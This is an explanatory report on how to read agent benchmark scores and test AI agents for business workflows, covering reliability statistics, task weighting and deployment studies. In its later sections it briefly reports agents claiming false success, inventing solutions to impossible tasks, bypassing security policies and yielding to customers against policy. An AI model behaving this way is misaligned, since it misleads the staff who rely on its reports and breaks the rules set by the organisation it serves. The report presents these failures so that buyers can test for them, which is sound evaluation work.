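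Opus 4.6 is an extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 54% and 72% in all five areas. But the 14 models that Li and colleagues did not train averaged 59% in retail and 33% in car insurance, so the difference between the two areas is not specific to one model.

### AutomationBench by business function

In early December 2026, Zapier's leaderboard listed these best scores:

| Function | Best score | Model | Second model | Lead in tasks |
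|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon, 64.0% | 4 |
| Operations | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 0 |
| Finance | 65.0% | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60.0% | 6 |
| Sales | 59.0% | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Argon, 58.1% | 1 |
| Support | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon, 45.0% | 1 |
| HR | 43.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon, 39.2% | 5 |

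The values in the last column are calculated. The percentages and the total of 657 private tasks are consistent with 117 tasks in sales, 120 each in finance and HR, and 100 in each of the other three functions.

The 25-point difference between HR and marketing is too large to attribute to chance, since its 95% margin of error is about 13 points. It may still reflect the particular tasks more than the kinds of work, because the HR tasks may contain more traps.

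The leads within each function are much weaker evidence. Even the six-task lead in finance would be convincing only if Neon and Carbon had different results on fewer than ten of the 120 tasks. The top two models at AutomationBench's launch differed on about 14% of tasks, or 16 to 17 out of 120.

Zapier also uses each model's best reasoning setting for each function. Neon's scores come from extra-high effort in sales and marketing, medium effort in finance and low effort in operations. A company that runs Neon at one setting should not expect to match all four scores.

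### CRM-Agent-Bench

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe a larger comparison they ran at Salesforce on 555 customer-service and back-office tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by GPT-5 mini, and uses tools to read and change invented records. After each customer message, the scaffold picks one specialist area, such as transfers or returns, and gives the agent only that area's tools.

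The grader can check the agent's actions, including their inputs and order, as well as the content of its replies, the final records, and whether it did anything forbidden. Only fully completed runs count toward the score. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a $15.50 payment correctly and told the customer about the 155 loyalty points. When the customer asked for more details, it ran the whole checkout again. The run failed because the account ended up with 310 points.

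Sixteen models completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, and the best eight were within three points of each other. The differences between business areas were larger:

| Area | Tasks | Average of 16 models | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer onboarding | 41 | 90% | 95.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Field service | 23 | 88% | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
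| Marketing | 21 | 88% | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Payments | 73 | 87% | 95.9% | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sales | 18 | 86% | 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| IT service | 66 | 85% | 95.5% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Retail | 95 | 82% | 91.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Travel | 93 | 77% | 83.9% | Inkling Small |
| Customer support | 125 | 56% | 68.0% | Muse Glimmer 30B |

All sixteen models did worse in customer support than overall. Support is also among the two weakest functions on AutomationBench, which suggests the work itself is hard for agents. But part of the difficulty may come from the scaffold, because support has more specialist areas to choose between than any other part of the benchmark.

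Rules that forbid some action or change also seem to make tasks harder. The models completed 67% of the tasks with such rules and 82% of the tasks without them. They followed every rule in 91% of attempts, and failed to finish the permitted work more often than they broke a rule.

Muse Glimmer 30B leads in support but ranks twelfth overall. It completed 85 of the 125 support tasks, three more than Claude Opus 5 and six more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overall leader. In retail, Muse completed 68 of 95 tasks and Gemini completed 87. A company that looked only at the overall ranking might never test Muse for support, although a lead of three tasks does not prove that it is the best choice.

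Two models can also have the same total but different weaknesses. GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning each completed 357 tasks, but GPT-4.1 Nano did better in retail (81% to 74%) and worse in support (32% to 42%).

Price is a poor guide to performance. Running all 555 tasks at list prices cost $191 with Claude Opus 5 and $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored slightly higher.

### A steady average made of unsteady tasks

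Banerjee and colleagues ran all sixteen models three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 464 tasks in the first round and 480 in each of the next two. Thirty tasks had a different result in the third round than in the second, but the total stayed the same because fifteen went from pass to fail and fifteen from fail to pass.

Changes like these mostly cancel out in an average. If the results of 30 tasks change, and each is equally likely to become a pass or a fail, the total will typically move by about √30, or 5.5 tasks. That is one percentage point on a set of 555 tasks, about as much as AutomationBench totals vary. On that benchmark's public tasks, *AssetForge* (Liu, Tang and Chen, 2026) reports 41.2% for a model's first run and 41.6% for the average of three runs.

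Some averages move more, such as Gemini's, which rose by nearly three points between the first and second rounds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness in their choice of words, did not make the results steadier.

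A company that relies on an agent every day will care about the tasks that change, which lower the agent's pass^k, its chance of success in all of k attempts. If the agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, and there are N tasks, then:

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

Gemini averaged 85.5% over the three rounds and solved 434 of the 555 tasks every time, so its pass^3 was 78.2%. If it had had an 85.5% chance of solving each task in each round, its pass^3 would have been about 62.6%. The actual figure is higher because many of its failures were on the same tasks from round to round.

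Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while another always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Both average 80%, but their pass^3 scores, which measure how often an agent solves a task in all of three runs, are 51% and 80%. The second agent is much easier to use, because a company can give it the 80 tasks it solves and keep the other 20 for staff, whereas someone has to check all of the first agent's work.

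The order of models can also change when they are ranked by how many tasks they solve in every round instead of by average score. Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest average across the three rounds, at 83.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both had more tasks that they solved in all three. The differences are small, about ten tasks.

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, which separates the models much more clearly:

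| Model | Average | Solved in all 20 attempts | Solved at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on average and by 30 points on tasks solved every time. Qwen can solve nearly 90% of tasks given enough attempts, but this is useful only if something can tell the successful attempts from the failed ones.

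When there are more runs than k, the correct estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent solves a task in 16 of 20 runs, this gives a pass^5 of 28%. The shortcut 0.8⁵ gives 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the shortcut is too high on average.

Average scores on general computer-use benchmarks also hide variation between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70% but solved only 61% of the tasks in all three runs. GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, averaged 58% and solved 45% in all three.

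Unclear instructions caused some of the variation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved every time rose from 45% to 58%, and Sonnet's rose from 61% to 67%. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Sonnet's share to 56%. A company can clarify its instructions, but keeping every screen the same is harder.

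### How much a score depends on the tasks

Even an agent that always gave the same result would get a different score on a different set of tasks. For a score p on N independent tasks, each run once, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

If an agent scores 60% on 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 points, so its success rate on work of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. With 360 tasks, the margin is about 5 points.

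Repeating the same tasks helps less than one might expect. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance into two parts. T is the variance between the agent's true success rates on different tasks, and L is the average variance from luck in a single attempt. With r runs of each task, the margin becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √((T + L/r) / N)

Suppose a 60% score has a variance of 0.24, with 0.16 (T) from differences between tasks and 0.08 (L) from differences between runs of the same task. With 40 tasks run once each, the 95% margin of error is ±15.2 points. Running each of those tasks 20 times reduces the margin to 12.5 points but takes 800 runs, while running 80 different tasks once each reduces it to 10.7 points with only 80 runs.

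Testers who count every run as a separate task will greatly underestimate the uncertainty in their results. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

Tasks made from one template cause a similar problem. An agent that can create one sales territory in Salesforce can probably create another with different names. If each template has m tasks and the correlation between their results is c, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision is:

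effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

SCUBA has 300 tasks, five per template. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tasks are statistically equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the margin of error on a 60% score rises from 5.5 to 9.6 points. If an agent always passed or failed all five versions together, the 300 tasks would be equivalent to only 60. To account for this, AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks done through APIs, also reports the share of scenarios in which an agent solves all three versions, as Liu and colleagues describe.

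None of these margins of error account for a benchmark having the wrong mix of tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the score more precise but no more relevant, and it would not resolve the doubts about scaffolds that Hardy and colleagues found in rankings of models.

### The same scores with a different mix of work

An average over several workflows depends on how much each one counts:

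average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_nsₙ

Here, s is the agent's score on a workflow and w is that workflow's share of the work. Suppose a firm has an accounts office and a service centre, each with 1,000 jobs a month, and is choosing between two agents.

| Workflow | Agent A | Agent B | Jobs in the accounts office | Jobs in the service centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account changes | 95% | 85% | 600 | 200 |
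| Refunds | 85% | 80% | 300 | 300 |
| Complaints | 50% | 68% | 100 | 500 |

In the accounts office, agent A would complete 875 jobs and agent B 818. In the service centre, A would complete 695 and B 750. A's average is 18 points lower in the service centre and B is ahead, although the agents are the same. If refunds stay at 30% of the work, B does better than A whenever complaints make up more than about 30%.

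The firm could also use both agents, with A handling account changes and refunds and B handling complaints. Together they would complete 893 jobs in the accounts office and 785 in the service centre. The firm would not have seen this option from the averages alone.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, the order of two models depends on how the tasks are weighted. Over all 555 tasks in the first round, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 82.7% to 82.0%. If each of the nine business areas counts equally, Sonnet leads by 87.2% to 86.7%. Equal weighting gives the 18 sales tasks as much influence as the 125 support tasks, so a few results can decide the order. One more failure among Sonnet's 23 field-service tasks would have put Opus ahead by this measure too.

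In Li and colleagues' results, Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, at 66.5% and 65.4%, but on travel bookings GPT-5.4 scores 68% and Opus 5 scores 50%. That 18-point difference is well beyond its margin of error of about 11 points. A hotel company that chose Opus 5 for its slightly higher average would probably get the worse agent for its main workflow.

### Reading a table of workflows

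The first thing to look for is the number of tasks behind each score. The table below gives the margin of error for a score of 60%. It also shows how much luck alone would raise the best score among 16 equally good agents, based on the earlier formula for choosing the best of several versions and assuming a correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks in the workflow | Margin on one agent's score | Expected luck in the best of 16 scores |
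|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 14 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 360 | 5 points | 3 points |

A score from fewer than about 40 tasks can reveal a serious weakness but can't distinguish between two decent agents. About 100 tasks give a margin of error of 10 points. If the table omits the margins, readers can calculate them from the task counts.

The usual formula for the margin of error fails for perfect scores because it gives a margin of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 18 sales tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench, but an agent with a true success rate of 85% would also do that about one time in twenty.

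The best score in each row should be read with the most caution. CRM-Agent-Bench tests 16 models in nine areas, and some of the resulting 144 scores will be high by luck. Muse Glimmer leads in support by 2.4 points, but luck could add five or six points to the best of 16 scores on 125 tasks. Muse is therefore worth testing on a company's own support cases alongside two or three other high scorers, using cases that were not used to choose the candidates.

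For important workflows, the buyer should repeat each task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure that runs every task five times and flags those whose results vary between pass, partial and fail. Five passes in a row are encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will achieve them about a third of the time.

The test should use the company's own settings too, since a 4K screen alone cut some agents' scores on simple tasks in UI-CUBE by more than half. The company should also repeat the test after upgrading the model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. After the training, its average rose by 4 to 15 points in all five of Li and colleagues' business areas. In the area with the largest gain, a bank's internal IT support, its success rate went up on 69 of the 104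 tasks and down on 28. Some of those changes were due to chance, but a company whose main workflow was among the 28 could have found the upgraded model worse.

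## What happens when benchmarked agents meet real work

No study from 2026 seems to have checked whether agents that score higher on public benchmarks also do better in deployment. The available evidence is less direct and comes from surveys of companies that run agents, a pilot at IBM, two benchmarks built from companies' own tasks, and a diary study of everyday use. In these cases, a published score was close to the real result only where the benchmark's tasks resembled the work.

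### How companies limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

About 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers fix the order of the main steps in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely, and it does so in an isolated test system.

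Benchmarks usually require agents to work unsupervised for much longer than real work does. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 30 tool calls per task on AutomationBench and 318 on OSWorld 2.0. One step in the survey may include several tool calls, but the difference is still large. The risk of a mistake grows with every step, so an agent that rarely completes long tasks in full may still be useful if it stops for approval every few steps.

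Companies also restrict what their agents can access or change. One agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the running system, and another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Of the surveyed agents, 52% serve the company's own staff, who can catch mistakes before customers see them.

Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluate their agents without a benchmark set. They rely on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. The other five teams built their own sets, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In the survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered the question said they rely on human checks.

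These teams could have learned little about their final systems from either a general or a domain-specific score, because those systems depended so much on the restrictions around the model. But Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached at least the pilot stage, so they cannot show that the restrictions caused the agents' success. Their participants also came largely from their own professional networks. Companies may allow today's stronger models more freedom.

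### From WebArena to a recruitment pilot

*From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (Shlomov, Oved and colleagues) describes IBM's attempt to use a successful benchmark agent, CUGA, in its own business. CUGA can use web pages, APIs and typed commands. It completed 61.7% of the tasks in WebArena and 57.6% of the harder set in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks done through APIs. Both were the best published results at the time.

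IBM runs recruitment for other companies, and from mid-2025 it piloted CUGA with its recruiters and analysts. They could ask, for instance, which source of candidates to prioritise for a vacancy. IBM first had to make several changes:

- It switched off CUGA's web browsing to comply with its governance rules. The WebArena score therefore measured a skill that the pilot did not use.
- It gave the agent 13 APIs that could read data but not change it, and removed or masked personal information.
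- It shortened and standardised the API descriptions, and added checks on the format of the agent's requests and answers.
- It attached a record of the data sources and calculations to the answers, so that analysts could check them.

The team also wrote a new benchmark of 26 tasks based on the analysts' work, and CUGA scored 87% on it. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. Both public scores would have been too low as predictions of that result. The closest published results are for AppWorld's easiest tasks, which took fewer than six interactions on average. CUGA scored between 84% and 92% on them, depending on the task set and the scoring rule. A buyer could have known to use those figures only after studying how simple the pilot's questions were.

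The pilot's business benefits are estimates from simulated workflows and were not tested for statistical significance. Shlomov and colleagues expect the time to answer a question to fall from about 20 minutes to between two and five. They call this an improvement of about 90%, but a fall to five minutes would be 75%. CUGA was still being considered for full production when they published, so the pilot does not show how it would perform with permission to change records.

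### AlphaEval: tasks from seven companies

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) contains 94 tasks collected from seven companies and keeps much of the vagueness of the original requests. Of the 14 combinations of model and scaffold tested, the best was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which scored 64.4 out of 100. Many tasks give partial credit, so this score is not the percentage of tasks it finished.

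| Type of work | Tasks | Average of 14 agents | Best agent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | 62.0 | 75.8 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 61.7 | 83.4 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Human resources | 11 | 30.0 | 35.9 |

The human resources tasks involve screening job applications. In one, the agent reads 24 CVs and chooses six people to interview, and the grader compares its choice with the company's actual decisions. If the company also chose six, picking names at random would score 25 on average. The agents' average of 30 across all the human resources tasks is not much better. But a low score may partly reflect the company's own taste, since another recruiter might also have chosen differently.

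No single overall score, general or domain-specific, could have predicted both the best agent's 76 in research and its 36 in human resources. AutomationBench also reports scores by business function, and human resources is the weakest function there too. That match may be a coincidence, because AutomationBench's tasks involve finding and changing records across applications, which has little to do with judging CVs.

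Scores also depended on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 dropped 11 points, to 53.5, in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6 in Codex and 54.9 in GitHub Copilot, so a model does not always do best in its own developer's scaffold.

Lu and colleagues also use the scores to value the best agent's work at $110,000 to $165,000, based on the cost of having people do the same tasks. This assumes that a report with 70% of the marks is worth 70% of the cost of a finished one. A company that has to rewrite the report would get much less value from it.

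### EnterpriseClawBench: one company's requests

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from requests that employees of one AI startup made to an agent between March and May 2026. Its 852 tasks, drawn from 5,291 candidate requests, include drafting project reports, checking accounts and preparing presentations. On a subset of 120 tasks checked by hand, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1.

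The researchers dropped a message that consisted only of a question mark, a request with a missing attachment, a task that depended on a dead link, and a request so unclear that the original agent had asked what the employee wanted. They also condensed longer conversations into single instructions, in one case cutting more than 4,800 characters of chat to about 1,900. This makes the test fair, since no agent can read a missing file. But an agent at work receives the original requests, and the score does not show how well it would handle them.

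Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three scaffolds but 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. According to Zhong and colleagues, Hermes more often blocked the model's actions until someone approved them, and some runs ended without a saved file. A company that adds its own approval rules could see a similar drop.

A general benchmark would have predicted part of this result. GPT-5.5 is ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, and it was also slightly ahead when both models did all 852 tasks in the same scaffold. Neither a general score nor a domain-specific score from another scaffold would have predicted Sonnet's drop in Hermes.

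The scores for slides, spreadsheets and other visual work need particular caution. An AI judge graded them, and in a check of 24 cases its rankings tended to run opposite to those of human raters (a correlation of −0.26, compared with 0.79 for text).

### Everyday commands from eight blind users

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight blind people used an agent for ordinary work on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The researchers recorded 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs. They built a scaffold that works with screen readers, which turn the contents of a screen into speech or braille. The model, GPT-5, received a screenshot and a text listing of the controls.

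GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands and partially completed another 34%. It did best when a command matched a visible control, such as changing a font or inserting a page break. It had trouble with options inside menus. When a user asked for a 15-by-15 table, for example, the agent stopped at the edge of the small grid that Word displays instead of opening the window for larger tables. Sometimes it missed only the last click, such as "Save" when exporting a PDF.

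A general benchmark score would have come close to 52.5%. GPT-5 scored 53.6% on OSWorld-Verified in UiPath's scaffold and averaged 58% on OSWorld in Agent S3. The similarity is plausible, since many OSWorld tasks are also short requests about office programs. The match is weak evidence, though, because GPT-5's published scores range from about 19% on UI-CUBE's complex tasks to 85% on its simple ones, and some score in that range was bound to be near 52.5%. GPT-5's 51.3% on SCUBA, where it also had both screenshots and a list of the controls, was about as close.

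SCUBA scores would have poorly predicted the smaller models' performance. When Kodandaram and colleagues reran the commands with four other models, a UI-TARS model completed 39.8% of them, whereas the UI-TARS version tested on SCUBA completed under 3% of that benchmark's tasks without help.

The setting limits how far these results apply to other people. Sighted users might change a font themselves and give an agent longer jobs, which would probably lower its success rate. The study also had only eight participants, left out web applications and used models from 2025 or earlier.

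The participants' choices also affected the rate. Some kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped requesting kinds of work it had failed at before. After trouble with advanced formatting in Word, for instance, some avoided similar tasks in OneNote. The agent would probably have completed fewer than 52.5% of all the tasks they would have liked to give it.

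### The nearest tests of prediction

A company's own test can predict how an agent will perform with real customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for an agent handling card-delivery inquiries at the digital bank Nubank, scores from simulated conversations correlated strongly with results from real customers. In A/B tests against earlier versions, customer satisfaction rose by 37 points on the bank's scale, and the share of cases resolved without staff rose by 29 points. Passing difficult customers to staff can raise an agent's satisfaction score, but it would have lowered the share of cases the agent resolved alone.

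This is good evidence for testing an agent on the company's own cases. It is less useful for choosing between models on a public leaderboard, because Gupta and colleagues compared versions of one agent that they were steadily improving, so both the simulated and the real results would tend to rise over time.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) compared public and hidden-task rankings from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and −0.13 for the 13 compared on carrying out tasks. With only 13 teams, the true correlation for carrying out tasks could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. The hidden tasks were also a test rather than a deployment. Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards are poor guides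 to deployment, but accept that there is too little evidence to confirm this.

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared benchmark performance with signs of popularity, such as downloads, for 50 agents and found a correlation of only 0.05. But it gave every agent without a published score the same neutral value, which would hide much of any real relationship. Popularity also depends on price and marketing, so even a strong correlation would not show that the agents did good work.

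### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark builders normally give an agent all the access its task requires. In a real job, the agent may lack a login or need someone's approval to change a record. Pan and colleagues found five teams whose agents could do less, or serve fewer purposes, because the agents had to work with older systems that had their own security rules. An agent can also score well on a benchmark by breaking such rules. Kirgis and colleagues warn that benchmark agents may bypass security policies or skip a confirmation that the real job would require.

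Every OSWorld run starts from the same saved machine, whereas the applications and models a company uses get updated. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept an old model running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its agent. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

Most benchmark instructions are clearer than everyday requests. Even when an agent can ask questions, as in OSWorld 2.0, the simulated user has the answers ready, whereas a real customer may not notice that a message is ambiguous. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-service tasks in a simulated computer shop, and the best model failed about 40% of them. In one task, a customer asking about graphics cards wrote that the name on the account "should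 be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name, but the customer was only saying whose account it was.

Speed rarely affects a benchmark score, but it matters more in some jobs than in others. Two-thirds of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues may take minutes or longer to respond. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code took 14 minutes per task on AlphaEval, which is acceptable for a report that someone will read the next day but too slow for a phone call.

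Some leaderboards publish the price of running a model, but not the cost of staff time spent checking its work. Suppose a job takes a person 20 minutes, the agent gets it right 66% of the time, and staff redo every failure from scratch. The agent saves about eight minutes per job if checking takes five minutes, but adds about two minutes per job if checking takes 15.

Benchmarks' most serious omission may be unnoticed errors. A benchmark that credits only full completion gives zero both to an agent that says it is stuck and to one that reports a wrong result as finished, as AutomationBench's agents often did. At work, the false report can do far more damage. When a purchasing problem in AlphaEval had no possible solution, most agents invented one instead of saying so. In a spreadsheet task from EnterpriseClawBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that all the profit calculations were accurate,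 although one of the two files contained many cells with an error code.

A benchmark's grader finds such mistakes by comparing the work with a known answer or a prepared list of criteria. Most deployments have neither. The team behind the insurance agent learns of some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

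## Which decisions each number can support

An organisation that adopts an agent makes several decisions, from whether to try one at all to whether staff can stop checking the agent's work. Public scores help most with the early decisions, where a mistake usually wastes no more than a trial. The later decisions depend on the organisation's own cases, rules and staff, so they require testing the agent on work from that organisation.

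| Decision | General computer-use score | Vendor's domain score | Test on one's own cases | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to run a trial | Shows roughly how long a task agents can finish | Shows whether agents can do similar work at all | Not needed yet | Giving up because of a low score on hardened tasks |
| Which models to shortlist | Rules out much weaker models | Adds models that do well on similar work | A few dozen cases can expose a serious weakness | Testing only the leader |
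| Which complete agent to buy | Very little | Useful if it covers the version on sale, with the same tools | Decides the matter | Buying an agent on the strength of its model's score |
| Which workflows to start with | Nothing | Suggests which kinds of work are harder | Gives a success rate for each workflow | Ignoring what an error would cost |
| How much checking to keep | Nothing | Nothing, unless it includes unreported errors | Gives the error rate and the share of errors the agent reports | Assuming that a 90% agent leaves only 10% of the work to check |
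| When to check less | Nothing | Nothing | Supports it, together with records of live work | Relaxing after a short run without errors |

### Whether to run a trial, and with which models

A trial can be worthwhile even if agents score poorly on similar work. Suppose staff check everything the agent does and redo its failures from scratch. If a job takes h minutes by hand and c minutes to check, and the agent succeeds with probability p, each job takes c + (1 − p)h minutes of staff time. This is less than h whenever:

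p > c / h

To save time on an invoice that takes six minutes to process and one minute to check, an agent has to be right more than 17% of the time. For a contract review that takes 60 minutes by hand and 45 to check, the threshold is 75%. If the work were as hard as Zapier's private tasks, Gemini 4 Argon's 51.3% on AutomationBench would be well above the threshold for the invoices but too low for the contracts. This calculation leaves out the agent's price, the cost of setting it up and any errors that the checkers miss.

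A general score is more useful for deciding how long a task to try. Agents fully complete far fewer of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0 than the short ones, so a first trial should probably use a task that takes a person minutes rather than hours.

A general ranking, ideally from several benchmarks combined, can exclude the much weaker models from the shortlist. A company can then reasonably test three or four of the rest, including one that leads on a domain benchmark close to the work. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose similarly, trying the most powerful models they could get and comparing the results on their own tasks. They found the cost of running the models negligible next to the experts' time, but a company with large volumes of simple work should include a cheap model too.

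### Which agent to buy

The buyer will use a complete agent, connected to particular systems with particular access rights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a standard way for banks to document such agents. The draft treats the same product as a different risk if it can only read test data at one bank but can change live records at another. Under the draft, a vendor's test result is evidence about the product but "never a substitute" for evidence about the agent as the bank has set it up.

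Agents with similar scores can also fail in very different ways. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed in all five attempts. But when a customer kept pressing for a refund or upgrade that the airline's policy did not allow, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The researchers found this by reading the conversation records. The difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two agents, but neither score shows it.

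### Which workflows to start with

A workflow is safer to deploy first if staff can check the result quickly and undo a mistake, so the best first choice may not be the one with the highest success rate. Hsu and colleagues rank actions largely by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading records and drafting text are at the safe end, while moving money, filing documents with a regulator and changing access rights are near the risky end. On this measure alone, an agent that reads records without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click, although reading sensitive data carries other risks.

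Vendor scores by business function can suggest where agents struggle, but they don't measure how much harm an error does. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of payments and 80% of support-ticket summaries. It may still be better to automate the summaries first, because a support worker who notices a bad summary can read the ticket.

### Building a test from real cases

The company should write down what counts as success before running any agent. For an invoice, the rule might require the right supplier, amount, tax code and cost centre, and no duplicate of an invoice already in the system. Some failures may be serious enough to rule out an agent however well it does on average. Hsu and colleagues call these limits "floors" and want them set before the runs, because people who have already seen the results may decide that a failed check did not matter.

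The cases should be a random sample of recent work, including requests with missing attachments and unclear wording. If staff pick the cases, they may choose memorable ones and miss the routine ones. A random sample has the opposite weakness, because it contains few cases of any rare type. If 2% of a company's invoices are credit notes, a sample of 200 will contain about four. The company can test another 50 credit notes separately and combine the results in their true proportions:

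overall success rate = 0.98 × (rate on other invoices) + 0.02 × (rate on credit notes)

Past cases come with the decisions that staff made, some of which will be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues searched for faulty tasks in τ-bench by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. After further checks, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. A company that tests several agents can search for faulty cases in the same way. It should also read the records of some successful runs, since the grader may have accepted bad work.

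A company has to keep part of the sample unseen until the final test. With 400 cases, it might use 200 to write instructions, fix problems and choose an agent, and save the other 200 for that test. If the chosen agent does badly on the saved cases and the company changes it in response, the next final test needs new cases, because the saved ones are no longer unseen.

The agent should run with the same model version, scaffold, tools, access rights and time limits it will have at work, in a copy of the company's systems where it can do no harm. The test should also include some of the irregularities of real work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models while making some tools fail, changing data formats and rewording instructions. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many were sensitive to the wording.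 A company can therefore learn a lot with little effort by having different employees phrase the same request.

The company should run each case several times to find the cases whose results vary between runs, but it should calculate its margin of error from the number of cases, not the number of runs.

### How many cases a rare failure needs

A test without a single failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact calculation for small drug-safety studies, and it works equally well for agents. If n independent cases produce no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is:

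upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so with 100 cases the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a month could pass such a test and still get about 30 a month wrong.

The same formula gives the number of cases a company needs. To show a success rate of at least 99%, it needs about 299 cases without a failure. Each failure raises the number considerably, as these figures for 95% confidence show:

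| Failures in the test | Cases needed to show at least 95% success | Cases needed to show at least 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A company that accepts 90% confidence needs fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to AI systems trained by trial and error, gives 45, 77 and 105 cases for a success rate of 95%.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds on exactly 99% of cases will get through 299 without a failure only about 5% of the time, compared with about 74% for one that succeeds on 99.9%. The company should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good enough invalidates the stated confidence.

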